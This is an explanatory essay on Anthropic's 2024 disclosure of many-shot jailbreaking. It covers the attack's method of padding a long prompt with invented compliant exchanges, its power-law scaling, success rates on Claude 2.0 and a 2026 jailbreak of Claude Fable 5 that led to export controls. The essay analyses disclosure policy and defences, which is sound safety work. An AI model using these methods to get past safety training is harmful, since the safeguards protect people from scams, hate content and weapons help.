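# Anthropic's April 2024 disclosure of many-shot jailbreaking

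## What Anthropic disclosed in April 2024 and whom it told first

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published a way to make large language models answer harmful requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. It called the technique many-shot jailbreaking and described it in a blog post, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and a research paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024). At the top of the post, Anthropic said that the technique worked on its own models and those of other companies, that the company had briefed other AI developers in advance, and that it had put mitigations in place on its own systems.

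Anthropic did not have a complete fix. It described the flaw as "not trivial to deal with" and said it was publishing partly in the hope that the flaw would be fixed sooner. The arguments for and against publishing depend largely on how much the paper helped attackers and whether publication helped anybody fix the flaw. Both depend on exactly what Anthropic released and who already knew about the flaw.

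### The technique and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. This initial training doesn't make the model particularly reluctant to discuss dangerous subjects, so developers then fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests, a step called safety training. They show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Safety training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, rather than a rule that it looks up before answering. A jailbreak is an input that overcomes this tendency and gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

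Many-shot jailbreaking became practical because models' context windows grew. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (word pieces). At the start of 2023, Anthropic wrote, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By the time of the post, some models could take in 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Anil and colleagues put the upper end at 10 million tokens, citing Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5. Longer windows let users give a model a whole book or codebase and ask questions about it.

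They could also give it many more examples. Language models can do in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). If someone pastes in a few customer reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review correctly. Researchers call each example a shot, and performance tends to improve with more shots.

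Many-shot jailbreaking applies the same process to refusals. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. The model still refuses after a handful of these exchanges, but becomes likely to answer after a very large number (Anthropic tested up to 256). Older models with short context windows have little room for this. Meta's Llama 2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, could not hold as many exchanges as the researchers tried on other models.

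The paper's main scientific finding concerns the way the effect grows. Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer after *n* shots, and took the average negative logarithm of that probability, so that a high value means a resistant model. They found that it follows a power law:

C × n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, this relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept, which describes the model's initial resistance. The exponent α sets the slope, or how fast added shots reduce that resistance. The curve never falls below K. The researchers saw the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions and common-sense puzzles. They therefore suspected that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, in which case a developer might struggle to remove one without damaging the other.

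### Who knew before 2 April

Anthropic mentioned its advance briefing in two sentences of the post. It said at the start that it had briefed other AI developers, and it wrote among its reasons for publishing that it had "already confidentially shared the details" with many researchers "both in academia and at competing AI companies".

The paper released the same day discusses, in a section on broader impacts, what disclosure might do for researchers, developers and attackers, but it doesn't mention a briefing. The later version of Anil, Durmus and colleagues' *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, accepted for the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, adds a sentence about one in Appendix A. After discovering how well the attack worked, the researchers wrote, "we ran a responsible disclosure meeting with many large language model providers". They wrote that they also presented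 their findings on mitigations there, so the other companies heard what Anthropic had tried and how well it had worked.

Anil and colleagues also described the disclosure in the checklist that NeurIPS requires authors to complete. Answering a question about social impact, they mentioned the meeting again, this time saying it was with "a number of" providers. Answering another about safeguards, they wrote that the disclosure took place before they submitted the paper, so that providers would "have time to prepare their systems against this attack".

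These accounts agree, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that a meeting took place, but they all come from the people who called it. Neither the post nor the paper gives the meeting's date, the companies that attended, or the time between the meeting and publication. Anthropic has not reported whether anyone asked for a delay. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral do not appear to have said publicly that they attended, or what they did afterwards.

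The conference version's reference list records that the researchers consulted OpenAI's model documentation on 28 January 2024, about nine weeks before publication, so the work was well under way by then. If they called the meeting soon after the discovery, as Appendix A suggests, the other companies may have had two months' notice or more. They may also have had much less, since "upon our discovery" is vague and the researchers may have waited until they had results worth presenting.

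Rajashree Agrawal, Rylan Schaeffer, Naomi Bashkansky and Samuel Svenningsen co-wrote the April paper but had no affiliation with Anthropic. Their institutions were Stanford, Harvard and the research centre Constellation. Schaeffer, Bashkansky and Svenningsen ran the experiments on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The acknowledgements thank ten more people for conversations and feedback, without giving their affiliations. It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic meant these people or a wider circle when it wrote of sharing details with academia.

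### The process Anthropic was borrowing from

The phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where it is now more often called coordinated disclosure. It means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the traditional form in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The finder keeps quiet for a limited period, typically a few months, while the affected companies prepare a fix, and then publishes. The finder may tell other affected parties privately during that period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has received such reports and coordinated between finders and companies since 1988.

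AI developers had begun to copy the arrangement before April 2024. On a page about its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic cited the security industry's practice as a precedent and wrote that it was piloting a disclosure process with other AI labs, though it conceded that nobody yet knew what the best practice was. On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, jointly announced that they were developing a process for sharing vulnerabilities and their mitigations. OpenAI published the announcement as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

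The many-shot briefing may have been an early use of this process, but no document connects the two. A briefing confined to the four companies behind the announcement would have missed Meta and Mistral, two of the developers with the most direct interest in it, since Anil and colleagues reported that the attack worked on both companies' models. "Many large language model providers" suggests a wider invitation, though it doesn't establish one.

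The 2024 case also differed from the security model in having no neutral party. Anthropic found the flaw, sold products that had it, and organised the briefing of its own competitors. In computer security, a body like CERT/CC would keep a record of who learned what and when, but here the companies involved presumably hold any such record. The Frontier Model Forum has since formalised the sharing in an agreement, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that covers threats and dangerous capabilities as well as vulnerabilities. Outsiders still can't see much of what the companies share under the agreement, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were asking them to make public how much they use it.

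One developer, Meta, publicly described its response in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). Meta cited Anil and colleagues, called long-context models vulnerable to the attack "without targeted mitigation", and reported that it had built such a mitigation. Because Meta cited the public paper, the passage does not show whether its engineers first heard of the problem in a private meeting or through the public disclosure on 2 April.

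### What Anthropic released and what it kept

Anthropic released the post and the paper together. The post summarises the research for general readers, and the paper gives much more detail on the experimental set-up, the measurements and the defences the team tried. Anil and colleagues later published a revised version in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024 and presented it as a poster.

The paper's NeurIPS checklist is the best guide to what Anthropic held back. Anil and colleagues answered no when asked whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, because they had run the experiments on "proprietary code, data and models". They gave the same reason for leaving out the computing resources they had used and some of the training details, but said they had fully described, to the best of their ability, the training details that did not depend on proprietary material.

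Anthropic published the method but not the materials. It called the attack "very simple", so withholding the materials probably hindered scientists trying to check the figures more than it hindered anyone trying to misuse the idea. The paper's closest equivalent to an outside check is a second set of experiments on HarmBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. A separate part of the team ran these experiments with its own code, and the researchers called them an "unofficial attempt" at replication.

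On disclosure, the NeurIPS version differs from the April version mainly by adding an account of the meeting. In both, the researchers wrote that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks currently outweigh the risk that people will adopt them.

### Press coverage and the OECD entry

The trade press picked up the story within hours. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers detail how 'many-shot jailbreaking' can manipulate AI responses* (2024) is time-stamped 19:46 Eastern time on 2 April. Its summary of the attack is accurate except where it says that models are "programmed" to avoid certain responses. Developers train models to refuse, and a long prompt can weaken refusals learned in training.

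Live Science mistakenly named Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's newest and largest model, in the headline *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*, although the article correctly reports that the researchers tested Claude 2. The paper's experiments use Claude 2.0 unless otherwise stated. The mistake may come from Anthropic's statement in its post that it was still studying mitigations for its models, "including the new Claude 3 family". That statement suggests Anthropic thought the newer models needed protection, but neither the post nor the main text of the paper gives a Claude 3 result.

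Live Science also reported that the attack worked on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT claim is imprecise. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, but they compared models from different companies using yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. The requests about weapons and disinformation that made the story striking came from the experiments on Claude 2.0.

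The paper does not support the claim about Gemini. In a footnote present in both versions, Anil and colleagues explained that they could not evaluate Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide the probability readings the comparison required. The abstract lists Google DeepMind among the companies that had recently lengthened their context windows, and a hurried reader could easily take this for a list of companies whose models the attack had worked on. The paper leaves open whether Gemini was vulnerable, and a model with a very long context window and conventional safety training might well have had the same weakness.

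The same error appears in a more official-looking source, a monitor of news reports about AI harms run by the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its entry, *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as affected. According to a label on the page, an AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry classifies the matter more carefully, as a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an incident, because the coverage described no actual harm.

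## The arguments for and against publishing

Anthropic could have stopped at the private briefing, waited longer before publishing, or published a shorter account, but few people discussed those options in public. No named researcher or security specialist appears to have argued that Anthropic should have held the paper back, and the trade press mostly repeated the company's reasoning. The closest thing to an objection was in Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*, which briefly warned that disclosure "may enable malicious actors in the short term" before returning to Anthropic's case for acting early.

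Anthropic wrote down its reasons for publishing, but anyone who wants the case for withholding has to build it from general arguments about disclosing flaws and from concessions by Anthropic's own researchers.

### Publishing after a private briefing

Anthropic gave four reasons in its post. One was that it wanted a fix as soon as possible and hoped that telling other AI researchers about the problem would speed up the search. The briefing had already reached companies able to change their models, but it had not reached everyone who might help. In the paper's broader impacts statement, which the April version credits to co-author Deep Ganguli, Anil and colleagues hoped that other researchers would develop a theory predicting why the attack works, and then a defence based on that theory. This is slow scientific work, much of it likely to happen in universities, and a company can't confidentially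 brief every academic who might have a good idea.

Anthropic also wanted to encourage a culture in which "exploits like this are openly shared among LLM providers and researchers". Taken literally, this supports the briefing better than the blog post, since providers and researchers can share exploits without making them public. But the most alarming results concerned Anthropic's own model, so publishing them also let competitors see the company risk embarrassment by announcing a flaw in its product.

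Anthropic may also have benefited from the disclosure. In *Anthropic Converts AI to Natural Stupidity*, the trade-press columnist Chandra Shekhar thought it had earned the company "a few brownie points". It came days after Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The disclosure could be right even if the company profited from it, but Anthropic's account of its own motives shouldn't settle the matter.

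The most important argument for publishing is that secrecy would probably have delayed attackers only briefly. Anthropic called the attack very simple, noted that researchers had already studied versions of it with short prompts, and thought somebody else would probably find the long version soon, if they hadn't already. Publication gives attackers an advantage only for as long as they would otherwise have been unaware of the attack. If that is a few weeks, even a modest benefit to defenders could outweigh it.

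Even if others would soon have discovered the technique independently, it might have stayed with a few enthusiasts for months, whereas publication in the news spread it to potential misusers within hours. But enthusiasts tend to post jailbreaks online, and a method that takes one sentence to explain would have spread quickly. Anthropic's prediction of independent discovery was reasonable, but the company did not estimate how soon it would happen.

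Anthropic's last reason for publishing was that developers should work on jailbreaks while the consequences of mistakes were still limited. It judged that the models of early 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that future ones might. Anil and colleagues similarly argued that deployment of the models in defence, healthcare and civil infrastructure was minimal but likely to grow rapidly.

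However, nobody can withdraw a published method when the models improve. Someone who learned the technique in 2024 could try it on every later model, and if developers had not fixed the flaw by then, the low stakes at the time of publication would matter little. Anthropic would presumably reply that attackers would know the technique by then anyway, and that developers were more likely to have fixed it if they started early. The timing argument therefore depends on the other two. It works if attackers would have discovered the technique regardless of publication, or if publishing sped up the fix.

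The paper also describes benefits that don't depend on a fix. Anil and colleagues accepted that it might be impossible to mitigate the attack fully, and suggested that their findings could then push public policy towards more responsible development and deployment. They also noted that lengthening the context window had looked harmless, yet it allowed an attack that developers had not anticipated or explored before release. They therefore recommended that companies have one team try to break each update, however minor it seems, and another team try to keep it safe. Governments and businesses deciding whether to rely on a long-context model can use this information even if no one repairs the flaw, and a briefing confined to AI developers would not have reached them.

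The researchers judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk of misuse, but gave no figures to support this. The word "currently" limits their judgement to models and uses like those of 2024, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing future jailbreaks.

### Publishing less, or later

The general case against publishing starts with what Anil and colleagues conceded: they had no complete fix, and malicious actors "can easily adopt" the method. They also called the harms from jailbroken models significant. People in computer security are usually most careful about flaws that are easy to exploit and hard to repair.

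Under coordinated disclosure in software security, researchers who find a flaw normally wait for the company to patch it before they publish, to keep attackers from learning of it while users have no defense. But they often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the patch is not ready. Researchers adopted deadlines because some companies delayed fixes indefinitely when nothing forced them to act.

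Anthropic's disclosure doesn't match either version. The company published without a complete fix, but nobody has described a deadline that had run out. The paper's NeurIPS checklist comes closest to claiming that the researchers followed the usual order. In response to a question about safeguards, Anil and colleagues wrote that they "provide an effective mitigation to the vulnerability" and had briefed providers. They were more cautious in the body of the paper, where they wrote that their most promising defence still needed to be tested for how much it would reduce the model's usefulness. A software company would call this a candidate patch and would not normally count it as a release.

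The usual practice of fixing a flaw before disclosing it might not suit many-shot jailbreaking. An engineer can fix a typical software bug by rewriting a particular piece of code and checking that the program still works. If many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning, as Anthropic's researchers suspected, there is no faulty part to replace, and developers may never have a complete fix. Waiting for one could have required competing companies and an unknown number of academics to keep the secret permanently, while the companies' customers experimented with long prompts every day.

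Patches also reach models unevenly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a defence for all its users at once, whereas many users of ordinary software put off installing updates. But Meta and Mistral had released Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for anyone to download, and neither company can change the copies that people already have. Delaying publication would have done little to get those copies patched. It would also have prevented little misuse, because a person who has a model's weights can often remove its safety training by fine-tuning it further, without needing a jailbreak.

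None of this rules out a shorter delay. Companies could make attacks harder without a complete fix. Anthropic reported more success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it than with further safety training, and a competitor could have built something similar in a few months. A fixed period between briefing and publication, as in software security, would have given every provider the chance to do this without keeping the research secret indefinitely. This is the best general argument against what Anthropic did, if it left its competitors little time. But Anthropic has never said when it briefed them, and if it gave them two or three months' notice, it did roughly what an advocate of delay would ask for.

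Publishing less is probably more defensible than publishing nothing. Anthropic's four reasons support telling people that the flaw exists and roughly how it works, but they give weaker support to publishing every experiment. The paper also compares several variations of the attack, and some of those comparisons are useful to an attacker. Anthropic could have published the main finding and sent the rest to other developers in confidence.

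Defenders need those comparisons too. A filter built to recognise one form of the attack may miss another, and Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might evade detection. Academics who propose a new defence have to test it against the same variations or risk overstating how well it works. The power law is easier to justify publishing. Developers can use it to see whether a defence has changed the exponent or only raised the intercept, a difference that a simple count of successful attacks can hide. Attackers gain less from it, since the practical lesson for them, to use more examples, is already in the summary. The arguments seem more evenly balanced for the variations than for the rest of the paper, and Anthropic didn't explain why it included them.

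### The view that there was little to disclose

Some developers were unimpressed because they thought the technique was obvious or already known. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, one wrote "I thought this was kind of obvious". They said they had already broken their own chatbot by filling its context window with believable example conversation, and had posted about it, but could no longer find the post. Another compared the technique to the older trick of priming a model with a suggestive dialogue, which people used before chat systems began to mark clearly who was speaking. Chandra Shekhar raised the same doubt in the trade press, asking "So, what's new?", but allowed that the finding could raise concerns about how developers train models.

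These remarks are some evidence of independent discovery. If a hobbyist had already found a form of the attack while testing their own chatbot, Anthropic was right that secrecy wouldn't have lasted. But the remarks are weak evidence that publication was pointless, because a technique can be obvious to people who enjoy breaking chatbots and still be missing from the tests that companies run before a release. Someone who suspects that a long prompt will weaken a model's refusals may also not know how many shots it takes, or that more safety training of the usual kind only postpones the problem.

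The more obvious the attack was, the less good or harm publishing it could do. The paper could hardly have sped up a fix if every developer already knew about it. To be consistent, someone who thinks the attack was obvious should consider the disclosure harmless and unimportant, which is close to what the forum posters seem to have thought.

The developer who called the technique obvious also saw no real harm in jailbreaks, since "the only effect is amusing text" and free use of somebody else's product. Anthropic's view was a less blunt version of this, that the models of the time posed no catastrophic risk, so the disagreement is about later models. If jailbreaks will only ever produce amusing text, publishing or fixing them doesn't much matter. But if future models can seriously help someone plan an attack, the habits developers form while the stakes are low become important, and dismissing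 jailbreaks in 2024 is a bad habit.

The poster who had mentioned the older trick doubted that a general-purpose model could ever resist every such prompt and proposed a separate moderation system instead of further changes to the model. Anthropic's more successful defences also worked on the prompt before the model received it. The poster reached a similar idea independently, which slightly supports the argument that more people should know about the problem.

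### Later arrangements for sharing flaws

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which covers jailbreaks and amounts to a more formal version of the private briefing. The Forum also said that, before the agreement, it had tried out preliminary briefings on its members' publications and had helped notify researchers at other firms about "several jailbreaking vulnerabilities" published by Anthropic. It didn't name many-shot jailbreaking or give dates, but the description fits, which makes it more likely that the Forum had a part in the 2024 briefing.

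Competitors who exchange technical information may breach competition law or give away trade secrets. Informal briefings leave this problem unsolved, so the Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. In its later, undated *Progress Update*, the Forum said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols through the new channel. It also planned to share some tools and resources that were "too sensitive to release publicly". A permanent private channel is the strongest practical alternative to publication, because it gives defenders the dangerous details while the public gets a summary or nothing.

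The Forum's sharing arrangement has limited reach. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Mistral or any university. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which would help Mistral more than it would help an academic with an idea for a defence. The arrangement also focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A general jailbreak probably qualifies, since it could be used to ask about those subjects, but one that mainly made models insulting might not.

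*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response: Frontier AI Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes sharing information about weaknesses from incident reporting, in which companies tell an authority about something that has already gone wrong. A regulator that relied on incident reports would not have learned of many-shot jailbreaking until somebody used it to cause harm. Sharing the finding only through the Forum's channel would not have informed the public either.

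Whether Anthropic should have relied on a private briefing alone in 2024 depends on how much the paper gave attackers that they didn't already have and wouldn't soon have found, and on whether publishing it brought a fix closer than the briefing alone would have. Even a slight benefit to defenders could justify publishing if attackers gained almost nothing, but if they gained a lot, the case for publishing needs evidence that it led to better defences.

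## How new and how dangerous the technique was

Anthropic defended publication partly by predicting that someone else would soon find the attack, and partly by judging that the models of early 2024 could not do catastrophic harm. Earlier research gives the prediction considerable support. The judgement about harm is harder to check, because the paper measured how often a model stopped refusing, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

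### The short versions of 2023

Anil and colleagues credited Rao and colleagues' *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) with proposing a version of the technique that used only a few shots, and Wei, Wang and Wang's *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) with studying it. Wei, Wang and Wang tried 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer instead of a refusal. The rate was 0% with no shots, 10% with one, 18% with three and 44% with five, the most they tried.

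A month later, the philosopher Millière (2023) came close to predicting many-shot jailbreaking. *The Alignment Problem in Context* argued that in-context learning works rather like temporary fine-tuning. Other researchers had shown that fine-tuning a model on as few as 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs could undo its safety training. If examples in a prompt have a similar effect, a longer context window gives an attacker more room to undo that training. Millière added that better safety training would just mean that attackers needed longer prompts, citing a theoretical paper by Wolf and colleagues (2023). That paper showed, under a simplifying assumption about how models use their context, that some sufficiently long prompt can draw out any behaviour a model is capable of.

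By the end of 2023, anyone could read about the basic attack, why longer context windows would make it worse, and the prediction that more training would only postpone it. Nobody had published the experiment, but others were doing closely related work. Anil and colleagues cited two teams that were increasing the number of examples on harmless tasks at the same time as their own work, and either team could have found the attack by trying the same thing with requests that a model should refuse.

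The attack had been practical for at least five months before Anthropic published it, which counts against the idea that discovery was imminent. Millière noted in November 2023 that Claude 2 could already take in 100,000 tokens, and the longest attacks in Anthropic's main experiment ran to nearly 70,000. The only outsider known to have claimed the attack in that time was the forum poster who could no longer find their own post. Context windows were growing quickly and more people were experimenting with them, so outsiders would probably have been more likely to find it in the next five months. Secrecy might have delayed discovery by a few months, but it is hard to believe it would have done so for a year.

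### What the 2024 paper added

The paper's contribution was scale and predictability. Anil and colleagues extended the attack to hundreds of shots and showed that good safety training had not dealt with the problem. On dangerous requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts they tried. Claude 2.0 resisted the short version of the attack almost completely, so a developer who repeated Wei and colleagues' five-shot test on a strong commercial model would have seen practically no harmful answers and could reasonably have concluded that the training had worked.

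"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also showed that the probability of a harmful answer rose predictably with the number of examples, or shots, in the prompt, following a power law. Because the researchers tracked this probability, they could see it increasing well before a harmful answer appeared in a sample. A model that gives no harmful answers in tests with eight shots may therefore still be on course to fail at 200.

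The paper gave attackers previously unpublished information by showing that, with enough examples, the method worked on the best-defended models of the day. This was a real addition to what Rao, Wei and Millière had published, though it was also the obvious next thing to try.

### How often it worked on Claude 2.0

For the main experiment, the researchers used a model without safety training to write roughly 2,500 questions in each of four categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. They checked 200 from each category by hand to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. The table gives the attack success rate for Claude 2.0 with no added defences.

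| Shots | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.78% | 0% | 0.39% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 8.20% | 11.72% | 3.91% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 64.45% | 39.84% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 67.58% | 57.42% | 39.06% |

With eight shots, the attack rarely succeeded. With 205, it succeeded on most requests in three of the categories, but violent and hateful requests, where it was least effective, still failed about three times in five. Milder misbehaviour was much easier to produce. In a separate test, researchers tried to make Claude 2.0 insult people who had asked innocent questions, and about eight shots were enough to succeed half the time. The success rate of many-shot jailbreaking therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants.

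The researchers also used Claude 2.0 to sort the answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses, giving it about a dozen hand-labelled examples. Its labels were correct for about 98% of a set of 2,000 hand-labelled answers. An error rate of 2% can't explain a rise from under 1% to over 70%, so there is little reason to doubt the trend. But this method only checked whether an answer was a refusal, so a vague or mistaken answer to a dangerous question could count as a successful attack, even though it would be of little use to a criminal.

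The comparison with older methods comes from HarmBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. The HarmBench paper found Claude 2.0 to be among the most robust models it examined. The best earlier method it listed against Claude 2.0, an automated one called PAIR, succeeded on 2% of requests, and jailbreaks written by people never succeeded. Many-shot jailbreaking with 128 shots succeeded on 31% of the 200 standard requests. The Anthropic team graded the answers with GPT-4 instead of HarmBench's own grader, but this probably did not inflate the result. When the team compared the two graders on about 200,000 answers, they agreed 91% of the time, and in most of the disagreements HarmBench's grader had rated the answer harmful and GPT-4 had not.

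This replication is the best evidence that publication gave attackers something useful. In March 2024, someone using the methods in HarmBench to get harmful answers from Claude 2.0 would almost always have failed. With the new method, they would have succeeded nearly a third of the time. The replication used separate code, which helps rule out a simple programming error, but it was run by the same team as the main experiment, with the same interest in the result.

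### Limits of the tests

The basic attack needed developer access, the paid channel through which programmers send text directly to a model. It did not work in the chat apps that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, because they did not let users insert an invented history of the conversation. Anil and colleagues listed this in their conference checklist as one of the attack's two most important limitations. It would have deterred casual users more than serious attackers, since companies sell developer access widely. However, a developer account gives the company somebody to investigate and block.

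The evidence about other companies' models is more limited than the press coverage implied. All five models tested gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the researchers used enough shots, but the questions were yes-or-no ones about personality traits. After a long run of answers in the voice of a psychopath, a model needs to produce only one more word in the same spirit. Writing usable instructions for something dangerous is a longer task, and one that safety training targets more directly. Claude 2.0 gave the bad personality answers nearly every time after about 128 shots, when it was still answering only 29% of violent or hateful requests. GPT-4 may well have behaved similarly, and the paper gives good reason to suspect that it would have answered dangerous requests under the same attack, but the paper contains no measurement of this.

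The paper has no error bars. The researchers argued in the checklist that they were describing trends, and that with a limited computing budget it was more useful to show the same trend on several sets of questions than to measure one precisely. That is fair for the main finding. They reported drawing 512 questions per category, which would give the mid-range percentages in the table a margin of error of roughly four points in either direction. The gap between deception and violent content is far too big to be chance, but the five-point gap between deception and discrimination at 205 shots might be, so it does not show that Claude 2.0 was more vulnerable in the deception category than in the discrimination category.

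### What a jailbreak could put at stake

A jailbreak can't get more out of a model than the model can produce. Anthropic's claim that little harm was at stake in 2024 was therefore mainly a claim about the models' capabilities, and it had some independent support. Millière, who was pessimistic about safety training, also thought the leading models of late 2023 raised no immediate concern about catastrophe. The harms he expected from them were closer to those in Anthropic's test categories, such as scams, hate speech and disinformation. These harms are serious for the people they affect, and a focus on catastrophe makes them easy to overlook.

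By 2026 Anthropic no longer described its models so reassuringly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making existing chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones, because weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic released the model with expanded biological safeguards.

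An earlier pair of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shows more directly what such safeguards prevent. The two share the same underlying model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In its assessment of chemical and biological risks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give its user roughly that model, whereas jailbreaking Claude 2.0 gave access to nothing comparable.

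The best experimental evidence suggests otherwise, at least for beginners. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot may not help much with either.

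These findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues studied people with no training, using models about a year older than Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic's warning was about skilled and well-funded groups. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a jailbreak would enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist who is stuck on one step. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. Even if none of them had used a jailbreak, that would be a worrying sign that some trained people want such help.

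Anthropic's 2024 judgement looks right for the models it covered. Its guess that future models might be different has also held up, though the evidence for this comes largely from the company's own assessments.

### The Fable 5 export controls

Within days of Fable 5's release, a reported jailbreak led the US government to force the model off the market. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials that the model had produced information useful for cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic invoking national security powers.

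The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reported. It imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology, and required Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

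The two sides disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. In calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as a narrow bypass that left most of the safeguards intact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government had reacted far more strongly than the Amazon researchers' findings justified. She had read their report, but Anthropic had given it to her.

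The government published much less of its reasoning. Anthropic said the order cited national security without giving details. The blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware headline in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls. That would be a complaint about the company's response, and it could be justified even if the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic eventually trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly flagged more ordinary coding work.

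On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity, because anyone with the Amazon report could test its main claim by giving the same task to other models. But most of that evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The episode is firmer evidence of how governments now see jailbreaks. No government is known to have restricted a model because of the jailbreak Anthropic announced in 2024, which worked across several kinds of harmful request, but a much narrower one in 2026 led to two models being unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks.

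Part of the trouble was that the industry had no agreed way of describing how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack.
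- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Anthropic promised more details. In its September system card, it reported that cyber testing of Opus 5.5 found no "critical-severity" jailbreak, so it was using some kind of severity labels by then. There does not seem to be a finished scale that the whole industry has adopted.

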